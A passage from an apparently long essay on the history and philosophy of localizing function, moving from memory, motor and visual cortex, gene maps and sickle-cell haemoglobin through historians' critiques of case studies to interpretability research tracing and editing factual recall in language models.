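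Dividing memory into declarative and procedural also led to new predictions. If the two depend on different tissue, some patients should have the opposite problem to H.M.'s. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire asked patients to predict the weather from cards that were only partly reliable clues. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages structures deep in the brain, remembered the session but did not learn the task. Patients with amnesia learned the task but remembered little about the session. This double dissociation is much better evidence for two kinds of memory than H.M.'s case alone.

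Researchers can also misuse the division between declarative and procedural memory. If they call a task procedural only because H.M. could learn it, they can't then cite his learning it as evidence for procedural memory. They need to classify the task beforehand, for example by whether people must consciously recall something to do it. Someone who renames a component of a neural network each time it responds to an unexpected input risks the same circular reasoning.

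The later divisions were less clearly progress. Bechtel objects that memory researchers have mostly sorted memory into kinds, without finding the operations that produce any of them. "Ornithine to citrulline" names what goes into a step and what comes out, but "semantic memory" names only a group of tasks. Henry Roediger and colleagues proposed in 1999 that different memory tasks draw on a common pool of operations, not on separate systems. They relied partly on brain scans of people completing the beginnings of words, in which the same areas were active whether or not the people had recently seen the words, though the visual cortex was less active if they had. When people had to use words they remembered from a list, those areas stayed active and two more became active. This is hard to explain if each kind of memory has its own system. But an area that looks the same in scans of different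 tasks may do different things in each, and Roediger and colleagues didn't specify the operations either.

Bechtel compares memory research with fermentation research in the late nineteenth century. Some physiologists explained fermentation by smaller fermentations of the intermediate substances, which repeated what they had to explain. Chemists counted the atoms that sugar would have to gain or lose, but couldn't tell which changes were possible. Biochemists made progress when they learned that reactions add, remove or move whole groups of atoms, such as phosphate. Psychologists haven't agreed on comparable operations for memory. Bechtel suggests that they use brain areas as clues. If the same area is active in two tasks that seem unrelated, they can ask what operation both might need, and then look for that operation in a third task.

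## Localization claims that largely survived

Historians and philosophers write about fermentation, heredity and speech because scientists had to revise their first localizations of them. These cases can't show how often localization fails, because they leave out the claims that lasted. Four of those claims concern movement, sight, the position of genes and a blood disease. Scientists have corrected parts of each, but the central claim still stands.

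### The motor cortex

In *Ueber die elektrische Erregbarkeit des Grosshirns* (1870), Fritsch and Hitzig reported that applying an electric current to the front part of an animal's cortex moved the limbs on the opposite side. Most physiologists had believed that the cortex doesn't respond to stimulation at all. According to an account reprinted in *Biographies de neurologues*, the effect also depended on which point they stimulated. Current can spread through tissue, so this result alone did not show that the point under the electrode produces the movement. Ferrier provided separate evidence for this when he removed part of a monkey's motor region and the monkey became paralysed on one side.

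From the 1930s the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the cortex of patients during brain operations. About half of the points produced a movement, usually of the foot, hand or mouth. He summed up the results in a drawing, the homunculus, which shows a distorted body stretched along the motor cortex with the feet at the top and the face near the bottom. The areas for different body parts overlapped a good deal, and Penfield called the drawing "an aid to memory", but textbooks presented it as a continuous map.

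Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, tested Penfield's map with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned seven adults at rest for 3 to 30 hours each and looked for places whose activity rises and falls together. They found the foot, hand and mouth areas in Penfield's order, but also three regions that interrupt the map, one between the foot and the hand, one between the hand and the mouth, and one below the mouth. Activity in these regions is closely linked, and also linked to a network that controls deliberate action. The pattern also appears in averages over thousands of people from other studies.

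The layout within the foot, hand and mouth areas also differs from the single line on Penfield's map. The hand area, for example, seems to have the fingers at its centre and the rest of the arm in rings around them. When Gordon and colleagues scanned two people making 25 different movements, moving the shoulder activated two places, one on each side of the hand's, where Penfield's map has only one.

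Researchers could have noticed the interruptions earlier if they had recorded the points where stimulation did nothing. They usually didn't, much as Gall didn't count people with prominent eyes and ordinary memories. When Gordon and colleagues reanalysed a recent large set of stimulations, they found a patch where stimulation had never produced a movement in any patient, and it coincided with the middle of the three regions.

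The function of the three regions is less certain. Gordon and colleagues propose that they help plan whole-body actions and adjust posture, breathing and arousal. In the same two people, these regions were more active while the person planned a hand or foot movement than while they made it. The preprint *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026) reports that the response to a cue was 3.4 times as strong as the response to the movement. This supports a role in preparation, although a cue also makes people pay attention to an instruction. Planning whole-body actions is also a much broader function than moving a finger, so researchers may have to divide it into narrower functions.

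### The map of the visual field

Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. Munk had shown this in dogs by removing one occipital lobe. *Human retinotopic mapping*, a 2025 review, describes how Salomon Henschen then examined the brains of patients who had lost half of their visual field and consistently found the damage in the striate cortex. This area, at the back of the brain, is also called the primary visual cortex, or V1.

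War wounds allowed a finer map. Tatsuji Inouye, a Japanese eye doctor, studied soldiers shot in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, and the British doctors William Lister and Gordon Holmes studied soldiers of the First World War. According to *Gordon Holmes and the Irish spirit of adventure*, Holmes measured where the entry and exit wounds lay relative to landmarks on the skull and inferred the projectile's path. He tested each man's vision repeatedly, first in bed with a hand-held instrument and later with larger ones. When a patient died of infection, Holmes examined the brain himself and compared the damage with the blind part of the visual field.

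On the resulting map, the rear end of V1 serves the centre of gaze, and the parts further forward serve the edges of the visual field. The lower half of V1 serves the upper part of the field, and the upper half serves the lower part. Damage to the lower part of V1 on the left should therefore cause blindness in the upper right quarter of the field. *Visual Motion Coherence Responses in Human Visual Cortex* describes a stroke patient with this loss, whose scan shows damage around that area. Another patient in the study had the same loss although V1 was intact, because the stroke had destroyed fibres leading to it. Vision tests alone can't distinguish these cases, so Holmes also needed the wound tracks and autopsies.

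In 1991 Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt compared brain scans with visual tests and found that Holmes's map gave the centre of gaze too little space.

Holmes's broader claim, that the brain has no visual areas outside V1, was wrong. The neurologist George Riddoch had reported that some soldiers blinded by wounds to V1 could still see movement in the blind part of their visual field. As *Area V5* explains, Riddoch attributed this to a specialization within V1. Holmes easily dismissed the idea because it was hard to see how a bullet could spare one function of a small area and destroy the rest. Neuroscientists later found a separate area, V5, that specializes in movement.

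The map also depends on how the brain develops. *Stimulus- and Neural-Referred Visual Receptive Field Properties following Hemispherectomy* examined a patient with one hemisphere removed and found that the remaining V1 still served only the opposite half of the visual field. But it also cites a person born without the cortex of one hemisphere who could see both halves, because the remaining visual cortex contained a map of each.

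### Sturtevant's map of the X chromosome

The gene map in the book by Morgan's group began with one of his undergraduates, Alfred Sturtevant. When a female fly makes eggs, her two X chromosomes can exchange segments, which geneticists call crossing over. In 1911 Morgan suggested that two genes are more likely to separate in this way the further apart they lie. Sturtevant realized that he could use the percentage of offspring in which two genes had separated to measure the distance between them, and he published the first map in 1913.

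The counts in Morgan and Cattell, in *Data for the Study of Sex-Linked Inheritance in Drosophila*, a paper that Sturtevant cited, are enough to work out a small map. One of their crosses involved three genes on the X chromosome, which affect body colour, eye colour and wing length. Male flies get their only X chromosome from their mother, so the traits of her sons show what she passed on:

| Where the mother's chromosomes crossed over | Sons |
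|---|---|
| nowhere between these genes | 580 |
| between the eye gene and the wing gene | 292 |
| between the body gene and the eye gene | 5 |
| in both places | 2 |

There are 879 sons, and the distances are:

body to eye = (5 + 2) / 879 = 0.8 per cent

eye to wing = (292 + 2) / 879 = 33.4 per cent

body to wing = (292 + 5) / 879 = 33.8 per cent

The body and wing genes are furthest apart, so the eye gene lies between them. If the three genes lie in a line, the two shorter distances should add up to the longest one. They nearly do, with a sum of 34.2 against a longest distance of 33.8. The difference comes from the two sons in the last row. Their mother's chromosomes crossed over twice, which restored the original combination of body and wing genes, so the last calculation misses both crossovers. Long distances on the map therefore come out too short. Sturtevant knew of this error, according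 to an encyclopedia entry on his paper, *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*. He mapped six factors to five positions because two of the factors for eye colour never separated. They later proved to be versions of the same gene.

According to a Macmillan genetics textbook, someone who had never heard of chromosomes could have drawn such a map. Geneticists later measured physical distances on chromosomes and found them only roughly proportional to the map distances, because crossing over is more common in some places than in others. Hinson, Sangston and colleagues (2026), in *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster*, interbred two strains of flies for 15 generations to find what made one strain more active. They expected a crossover about every 0.74 million letters of DNA, but could narrow the search only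 to a region of about 3.5 million, because the chromosomes had crossed over mainly where the two strains had nearly identical DNA. Hinson and colleagues also found that the old data, from before laboratories kept distinct strains, fit the DNA almost perfectly.

### Sickle-cell haemoglobin

In people with sickle-cell anaemia, the red blood cells bend into crescents when oxygen is low, and the body destroys them faster than it can replace them. In the 1940s about 8 per cent of Black Americans had cells that could sickle, but only about one in forty of these people had the anaemia. The others, called carriers, usually had no symptoms.

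Pauling, Itano and colleagues (1949), in *Sickle Cell Anemia, a Molecular Disease*, compared haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from 15 patients, 8 carriers and 7 healthy adults. A protein in an electric field moves in a direction that depends on its charge, which in turn depends on the acidity of the solution. At pH 6.9 the patients' haemoglobin moved as a positive ion and the healthy adults' as a negative one. Normal haemoglobin had no net charge at pH 6.87, and the patients' had none at 7.09. A change of one pH unit alters the charge on a molecule by about 13, so the difference was

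0.22 × 13 ≈ 3 charges per molecule

or between two and four, allowing for error.

The carriers had both kinds of haemoglobin, with about 40 per cent of the sickle type. Pauling and colleagues inferred that patients have two copies of the sickle version of a gene and carriers have one. The geneticist James Neel independently reached the same conclusion that year. The proportions in the population also fit this explanation. If 8 per cent of people have at least one copy and couples form at random, about one in 48 of these people should have two copies, close to the observed one in 40.

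Pauling and colleagues didn't know what the chemical difference was. They thought it was probably in the protein, because the iron-containing part of the molecule seemed identical. They also guessed that the two versions of the gene might make different enzymes, which would then help make the two haemoglobins. In fact, the gene directly specifies one of haemoglobin's protein chains.

Ingram cut normal and sickle haemoglobin into fragments with an enzyme and found that only one fragment differed, which he reported in *A Specific Chemical Difference Between the Globins* (1956). In 1957 he identified the difference. In this fragment, the sickle protein has the amino acid valine where the normal protein has glutamic acid. Valine lacks glutamic acid's negative charge, and each haemoglobin molecule contains two copies of the altered chain, so the sickle type has two fewer negative charges. This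 agrees with Pauling's estimate.

The altered amino acid causes the disease but doesn't determine how severe it is. Some patients keep making large amounts of foetal haemoglobin, the kind present before birth. It prevents sickle molecules from joining into the fibres that deform the cell, so these patients are usually less ill. Variants of other genes, including *BCL11A*, affect how much foetal haemoglobin a person makes. They act like the modifiers in Castle's rats.

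### What the surviving claims share

Each of the four claims assigns a narrow function to a part. Holmes's map shows which part of the visual field each point of V1 serves, but not how people recognize what they see there. He was wrong when he claimed more than his patients' wounds could show. Sturtevant's map gives only the positions of genes.

The claims also rest on methods that fail in different ways. Current from an electrode can spread, and a surgeon may cut fibres that come from elsewhere, but these two errors are unlikely to lead to the same wrong location. For sickle-cell disease, Neel's work on inheritance could easily have disagreed with the electrical measurements.

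In most of these cases the part is also close to an input or output that scientists can observe. The motor cortex sends fibres to the spinal cord, V1 receives its main signals from the eyes through a single relay, and Warburg's iron enzyme reacts directly with oxygen. Sturtevant's genes are many chemical steps from eye colour, but he needed the colour only to mark which chromosome a fly had inherited.

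Broca's claim had some of these features. He assigned his region only articulate speech, not language in general, and the region lies next to the part of the motor cortex that moves the mouth. Lelong's brain seemed to confirm the finding from Leborgne's. But both cases relied on the same method, and more strokes of the same kind could not separate the effects of damage to the region from those of damage to the fibres beneath it. Similarly, researchers who trace a language model's capability to a few attention heads are still using a single method if they only repeat ablations. Articulate speech was also a less narrow function than it seemed, since Broca was unsure which ability he had located.

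Such faults in Broca's claim are easy to find now that we know how it turned out. Someone in 1865 might reasonably have judged that it had all three features. The features are also neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to survive. Neuroscientists still accept that new declarative memories depend on the tissue H.M. lost, although this function is broad and far from the senses and the muscles. Penfield's continuous map concerned simple movements that he could see, but it was wrong about the regions in between.

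Nobody appears to have counted how many localizations succeeded and how many failed. We can't estimate a success rate from the four survivors or the revised cases, because the survivors are famous partly for having lasted, and claims that failed quickly are easy to forget. A count would also depend on how each claim is worded. For example, the claim that the motor cortex controls movement has survived since 1870, but the claim that it contains a continuous map of the body lasted less than a century.

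## Historians' objections to these case histories

Philosophers and textbook authors usually tell these cases the same way. A researcher assigns a whole task to one part, an experiment shows that other parts matter, and someone divides the task among the parts. Historians who study these episodes object that this story is too neat and leaves out dissenters, accidents, and reasons that had little to do with evidence.

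### Rational reconstruction

A rational reconstruction explains an episode in science by showing that scientists had good reasons to accept or reject their theories when they did. What counts as a good reason depends on the writer's theory of scientific method. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, Lakatos (1970) called whatever such a theory can explain "internal history" and left the rest, "external history", to psychologists and sociologists.

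The boundary between the two depends on the theory of method. In 1859 astronomers found a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't account for, but physicists kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one 56 years later. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory that conflicts with an observation, which would make those physicists irrational. Lakatos could count them as reasonable, because he thought scientists may keep a theory while it goes on producing new successes. In *Beyond footnotes*, Schindler says the most promising idea in Lakatos's essay is that we can compare theories of method by how much of the history each makes rational. Schindler adds that some historical facts matter more than others, so simple counting won't settle every dispute.

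Lakatos also angered historians by suggesting that a writer could tell the rational version in the main text and indicate in footnotes how actual history "misbehaved". He did this at least once, with the chemist William Prout, who had proposed that all atomic weights are multiples of the weight of hydrogen. In Lakatos's text, Prout knows that the atomic weight of chlorine is 35.5 and holds on to his idea anyway. The real Prout thought it was 36, as Lakatos admits in a footnote. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, called this kind of writing "philosophy fabricating examples". Lakatos later described the footnote remark as an unsuccessful joke, and Schindler thinks the distortion of Prout was minor.

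Anyone who studies how scientists make discoveries will be tempted to emphasize methods that other researchers could use and to play down accidents. Buchner noticed cell-free fermentation by accident, because he had added sugar to his yeast juice as a preservative. The step from one enzyme to several looks much more like a method, so it becomes the centre of the story. Hindsight also makes the experiments that led towards twelve enzymes look more important than they did at the time.

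Bechtel and Richardson set themselves a stricter standard than Lakatos did, because they want their account of discovery to be psychologically and historically realistic. They describe the choices scientists faced, so what Buchner and Broca actually believed matters to them.

### What chemists forgot about zymase and Warburg's enzyme

The historian Robert Kohler studied how Buchner's discovery came about in *The background to Eduard Buchner's discovery of cell-free fermentation* (1971), and a second paper a year later examined how scientists received it. He argued that their reactions depended partly on their training and on what they already believed about protoplasm, the living substance of the cell. Those who thought of the cell as a collection of enzymes had little trouble accepting zymase, while those who thought protoplasm worked as a whole had reason to suspect that Buchner had squeezed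 some of it out. This complicates the simplest account, in which believers in a special living force resisted the discovery until Buchner's experiments defeated them. Shao (2023) notes that some people have attributed the discovery to luck. Luck may explain why Buchner saw the gas, but it does not explain why other scientists believed him.

Belief in a single enzyme was also less firm than the usual account suggests. An early textbook chapter, *Enzymes*, attributes fermentation to "a special enzyme or mixture of enzymes called zymase", which includes a possibility that chemists supposedly discovered only when the single-enzyme explanation failed. Buchner himself was working with two enzymes by 1904. The case is therefore weak evidence that a whole field first committed itself to one component and then had to abandon that view.

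Later accounts of respiration research left out more of its history. According to Kohler's *The Background to Otto Warburg's Conception of the "Atmungsferment"*, Warburg's idea of a respiratory enzyme came partly from his work between 1908 and 1912 on narcosis, the effect of anaesthetics on cells. He was also deeply influenced by the biologist Jacques Loeb's theory of the membrane that forms around a fertilized egg. He first thought of the enzyme as iron combined with colloids, the finely dispersed material of the cell, and only gradually came to describe it as a specific protein containing haem. By then chemists were rapidly identifying enzymes, coenzymes and vitamins. They had nearly stopped discussing active structure in the cell, and they forgot where Warburg's idea had come from.

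The claim that Warburg assigned respiration to one enzyme describes his view around 1930 better than his view in 1914. If he is assumed to have held it all along, biochemists seem to have learned about the separate enzymes first and about the importance of the cell's structure last, when Mitchell showed that the respiratory chain can't drive ATP production without a closed membrane. But Warburg's generation had started with structure and then dropped it. Their idea of structure was vague and quite different from Mitchell's proton gradient, so his discovery was new. He wasn't, however, the first to think that a list of enzymes would be insufficient.

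### Clinics, careers and popular phrenology

Robert Young's 1970 history of brain localization is largely about where the lists of functions came from. Young argued that Ferrier and his contemporaries took the categories of movement and sensation from the psychology of Alexander Bain and Herbert Spencer, rather than discovering them by studying the cortex. Bain and Spencer explained the mind by associations between sensations and movements, and the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson brought this approach into the study of the brain.

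If Young is right, physiologists changed what they were trying to explain because a different theory of the mind was available, and not only because Gall's organs had failed. The change was still an improvement in one respect, since Ferrier could test whether a monkey moved its arm, whereas Gall could not test for a faculty of religion. But physiologists mostly stopped asking Gall's question about differences in character and talent without having answered it.

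In *Regions of the Mind* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star studied the British researchers who established localization between 1870 and 1906. Physicians, surgeons, pathologists and physiologists all contributed evidence with serious gaps. Patients' tumours seldom damaged just one area, and results from monkeys might not apply to humans. Star argued that each group relied on the others to fill its gaps, so the theory came to look more certain than any of the work behind it. Hospital posts and the new practice of brain surgery also gave people a professional stake in localization.

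Her argument affects one of the best reasons for trusting a localization, which is that several methods agree. Agreement is strong evidence only if the people using each method could have reached a different answer. If a physician uses Ferrier's map to interpret an ambiguous case, that case can't then confirm the map. Some tests did not have this weakness. In 1884 the London physician Alexander Hughes Bennett worked out from a patient's symptoms where a brain tumour must be, and the surgeon Rickman Godlee opened the skull there and found it. Professional alliances can't explain why Bennett's prediction was correct, though they may explain why the two men were willing to operate.

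Roger Cooter's *The Cultural Meaning of Popular Science* (1984) treats phrenology in Britain as a social movement. Its followers formed societies, went to lectures and read self-improvement manuals. Many cared less about the anatomy than about the doctrine's promise that people could know their own abilities and organize society accordingly. Flourens's pigeon experiments had little bearing on that appeal, so phrenology is a poor example of experiments correcting a bad localization, at least among the public. The faults in Gall's reasoning, however, don't depend on who believed him or why.

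In *Lost Words* (2000), L. S. Jacyna reads physicians' reports on patients with aphasia as a kind of narrative, in which the physician decides which of the patient's words and actions to record and how to arrange them. Anyone who treats these reports as raw data is therefore relying on observations that the physician had already sorted, sometimes with a theory in mind. Researchers can correct only part of this, because Dronkers and colleagues could scan Leborgne's brain but nobody can test his speech again.

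### Weldon's peas

Gregory Radick's *Disputed Inheritance* (2023) reconsiders the work of Weldon, Bateson's opponent. Mendel had classed his peas as yellow or green and as round or wrinkled. In 1902 Weldon examined peas from commercial varieties and found a continuous range of colours and shapes between these classes. He thought Mendel's followers had mistaken a simplified description for a law, and that the effect of a hereditary factor depends on the rest of the plant's ancestry and its surroundings. He died in 1906, leaving a book on inheritance unfinished.

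Radick argues that genetics could have begun with this variability and treated Mendel's clean ratios as a special case. He and his colleagues taught university students a course revised along these lines, and the students who took it came away less inclined to think that genes determine traits regardless of circumstances.

In 1915 Morgan's group wrote that a trait is the joint product of many genes and the environment. This looks less like a discovery once we know that Weldon, an opponent of Mendelism who died in 1906, had said something similar before the theory was established. But Weldon could not say which factors interact, or how. Bateson's two factors for flower colour predicted the results of particular sweet pea crosses, which a general warning that ancestry matters can't do. The Mendelians may have needed their oversimplified factors to make the warning precise, though Radick argues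 that biologists never gave the alternative a proper trial.

### The dilemma of case studies

Even an accurate history might not support a philosophical conclusion. Pitt (2001) argues in *The Dilemma of Case Studies* that if philosophers choose a case because it illustrates their claim, it can't show that the claim is true, since they may have selected or shaped the history to fit. If they start with the case, they have no good reason to generalize from it, or from two or three like it. He concludes that even very good case studies don't support philosophical claims and are at best heuristics.

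The famous revised localizations are open to this objection. A reader who generalizes from them is relying on selected cases, as young Gall did when he noticed the good learners with prominent eyes.

Pitt also doubts that scientific concepts stay the same over time. Galileo observed by looking through a telescope, whereas observing Jupiter's moon Io now involves a space probe, encoded signals and several computer programs. The meaning of "function" has arguably changed too. For Gall it was a talent or a trait of character, for Ferrier the movement of a limb, and for Beadle a single chemical reaction. A philosopher who says that localizations of function tend to fail may be grouping together claims that have little in common. Pitt also points out that we can learn from the past only as far as it resembles the present, which seriously limits what we can infer about neural networks from yeast.

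The philosopher Richard Burian answers in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* that the dilemma troubles only those who expect universal rules about science. He recommends following one problem over a long period, or comparing how different laboratories dealt with it. Such studies yield standards that hold for one area of science, and even those may turn out to be wrong.

One of his examples is the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet, who from 1927 studied where the nucleic acids, DNA and RNA, occur in embryos. By 1940 he could stain the two separately, using an enzyme that destroys only RNA. He found that RNA decreased as DNA increased, and reasonably but wrongly guessed that the embryo makes DNA out of RNA. He kept improving his methods, and by 1952 he had strong evidence that DNA stays in the nucleus, that RNA leaves it, and that proteins seem to form on ribosomes, which contain much of the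 cell's RNA. Brachet mapped the substances before he had a theory of what they do, so his work doesn't fit a sequence that starts by assigning a whole task to one part. A philosopher who looked only for that sequence would probably have left him out.

Burian also describes how François Jacob and Jacques Monod settled a disagreement about whether other molecules act directly on DNA. Jacob thought they do, and Monod disagreed. Jacob could transfer genes between bacteria, and Monod had bacteria in which he could control the production of one enzyme. They combined these to introduce the gene for the enzyme into bacteria that lacked anything to block it. The bacteria began making the enzyme within seconds, but after about an hour something in the cell stopped them. These experiments eventually decided the question in Jacob's favour. Burian draws the modest rule that researchers who disagree because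 of their assumptions should look for tools that can identify the disputed thing very precisely. The example also limits Star's argument, because the collaboration exposed a mistaken assumption instead of hiding it.

Hasok Chang (2007), in *Beyond Case-Studies*, says that history relates to philosophy as the concrete does to the abstract, and gives up the idea that cases are a sample from which to generalize. A historian who can't describe an episode with existing concepts has to invent new ones, which may be useful elsewhere. The history of the thermometer led Chang to the concept of epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from a standard they can't yet justify and use it to build a better one. Extinct's *Doing History & Philosophy of Science like Paleontology* (2017) similarly describes case studies as a way to develop conceptual tools. Direct localization can be such a tool even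 if most research doesn't begin with a direct localization. But a concept that fits an old episode may be useless in a new one, so someone still has to try it on research whose outcome is unknown.

Kinzel argues in *Narrative and Evidence* that case histories are evidence, within limits. They can tell philosophers something new, force them to revise a belief, and make a claim somewhat more credible. She doubts that they can decide between rival philosophical views, and her example is the dispute over phrenology in Edinburgh. The historian Geoffrey Cantor explained the dispute by differences over theology, philosophy and method, while Steven Shapin explained it by social class and politics. Both used a wide range of sources carefully, and each called the other's explanation incomplete. Cantor complained that Shapin did not show how social position turns into scientific belief, but Shapin did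 not accept that the two were separate to begin with. The standards they shared were too weak to decide between their explanations, and the stronger standards already favoured one side.

This difficulty affects some historical claims much more than others. Historians may never agree on whether Buchner's critics were mainly vitalists or mainly cautious, but they can agree that Harden and Young's washed residue hardly fermented sugar until the two chemists added boiled juice.

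### Lists of errors and predicted stages

Bechtel and Richardson don't claim to have found a law of scientific progress. They regard their two heuristics as fallible, because nature can't always be divided into parts to a significant degree. They also describe points where scientists can make different choices and arrive at different kinds of explanation, so their account doesn't require every field to follow the same route.

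Researchers in a new field could turn these case histories into a list of possible errors. An interpretability researcher who ablates an attention head and sees a model fail might consult the list and check whether the model needs other heads too. A single case is enough to put an error on the list, because it shows that competent scientists can make that error, even if a philosopher chose the case to illustrate it. If Kohler or Jacyna shows that a particular scientist did not make the error, the list loses an example, but the check remains worthwhile because its logic doesn't depend on history.

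She could also use the cases to predict what will happen next in her field, expecting that once a claim about one head fails, researchers will attribute the task to several heads and then discover feedback between them. This use depends on much stronger assumptions about the history. The cases would have to be typical, which nobody has shown. The stages would also have to occur in that order, which Warburg's early interest in structure and Weldon's early objections make doubtful. The causes of that order would have to operate in her field too, and if Young and Star are right, the causes in brain research included Victorian psychology and the organization of London hospitals.

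The list contains only errors that someone eventually noticed. It can't include mistaken localizations that textbooks still accept, so a claim about a network could pass every check and still be wrong for a reason no historian has yet described.

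## How factual recall in language models was traced from one site to several steps

A language model that continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must get the fact from its weights, because the sentence doesn't contain it. Researchers first assigned such facts to particular neurons or layers, and later divided recall into several steps, much as biochemists replaced zymase with a pathway. They describe a fact as a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (being in a certain city), which the sentence gives, and an attribute (Seattle), which the model must supply.

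Damai Dai and colleagues made an early claim of this kind in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They estimated how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer and called the most important ones for a fact its knowledge neurons. The model expressed the fact less strongly when they suppressed these neurons and more strongly when they amplified them. They acknowledged that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and had hardly studied how the neurons interact. A neuron that passes on a fact retrieved elsewhere would give the same results in these tests as one that stores it. Researchers also dispute whether such neurons store knowledge at all.

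### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. For the sentence about the Space Needle, it works as follows:

1. They run the model on the sentence and store all its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. They run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model has now lost much of the information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
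3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one word and one layer they put back the activations stored in step 1. The rest of the computation continues from there. If "Seattle" becomes more probable, the restored activations carry information that the model needs for the answer.

They repeat the third step for every word and layer, which gives a map of the places where restoration helps. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced a nearly identical sentence. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one place raised it to 0.6, that place would have recovered

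(0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 65 per cent

of what the noise had destroyed.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations of only the fifteenth layer at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoration also helped in the last layers at the last word of the sentence, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

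Restoring the output of the feed-forward blocks at the end of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies this to the end of the sentence. Their account already had two steps, but it placed the facts themselves only in the feed-forward blocks. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

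### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues tested this account by changing the weights of one feed-forward block. They treated its second table of weights, *W*, as a memory that turns a list of numbers for the subject, the key *k*, into a list that encodes what the model recalls, the value *v*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed its key, searched for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaced *W* with

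*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*<sup>T</sup> / (*u*<sup>T</sup>*k*), where *u* = *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*

If we multiply *W*<sub>new</sub> by *k*, the added term becomes *v* − *Wk*, so the result is *v*, as intended. *C* summarizes the keys that the block receives from ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other memories. This method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing and 99.8 per cent afterwards.

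This is weaker support for the traced location than it looks, because retraining a single layer on the new fact achieved 99.6 per cent on the same measure. A high score therefore doesn't depend on treating the block as a memory.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. ROME and a later method edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing put many facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best on the facts that tracing finds at the edited layer. At layer 6 the correlation between the strength of tracing and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in editing success one can predict:

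| Predict from | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| the choice of layer | 94.7 per cent |
| the tracing result | 1.6 per cent |
| both | 94.8 per cent |

ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer probably accounts for most of the variation that the choice of layer explained. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

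Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all layers add to the same lists of numbers. If an edit at almost any layer makes the model answer "Paris", then an edit that works at layer 6 doesn't show that the old fact was in layer 6. They still think that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where an edit works best.

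Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an even clearer example of the problem, although it concerns truthfulness rather than recall of a stored fact. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones, picked the 16 attention heads where the probes did best, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each of those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this in a model with 1,024 heads and found that 16 random heads worked much worse, which seemed to confirm the location.

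They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The best edit to the 16 chosen heads made the model about as truthful as retraining it without limiting the change to particular heads, but so did the best edits to random heads. Editing a single head was enough for five of 24 heads picked at random, and none of these five had done well in the probe test. The first comparison was misleading because the probes and the simple edit used the same activations, so the edit was probably poor wherever the probes did badly. An optimized edit may also add a behaviour that the head had nothing to do with before. The experiment shows that edits like these can't locate truthfulness, but not that truthfulness has no location.

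Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, in any order. They applied an edit at different layers and compared its success with the tracing results. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream. In Dream, edits kept working in later layers where tracing found little. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is between locating and editing.

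The LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding. Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared layers, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a fact predicts how well editing that fact works. Tracing can identify a good region on average and still be useless for choosing a layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them.

### Three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) asked how a fact gets from a model's weights to its answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 unfinished sentences each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models continue with "Apple". They prevented the last word from receiving information directly from chosen earlier words, over several neighbouring layers at a time, an idea taken from gene knockouts. Blocking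 information from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking information from the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last word before information about the subject does.

They proposed three steps:

1. The early feed-forward blocks enrich the subject, adding information about it to the list of numbers at the end of its name.
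2. Attention carries the relation to the last word.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject.

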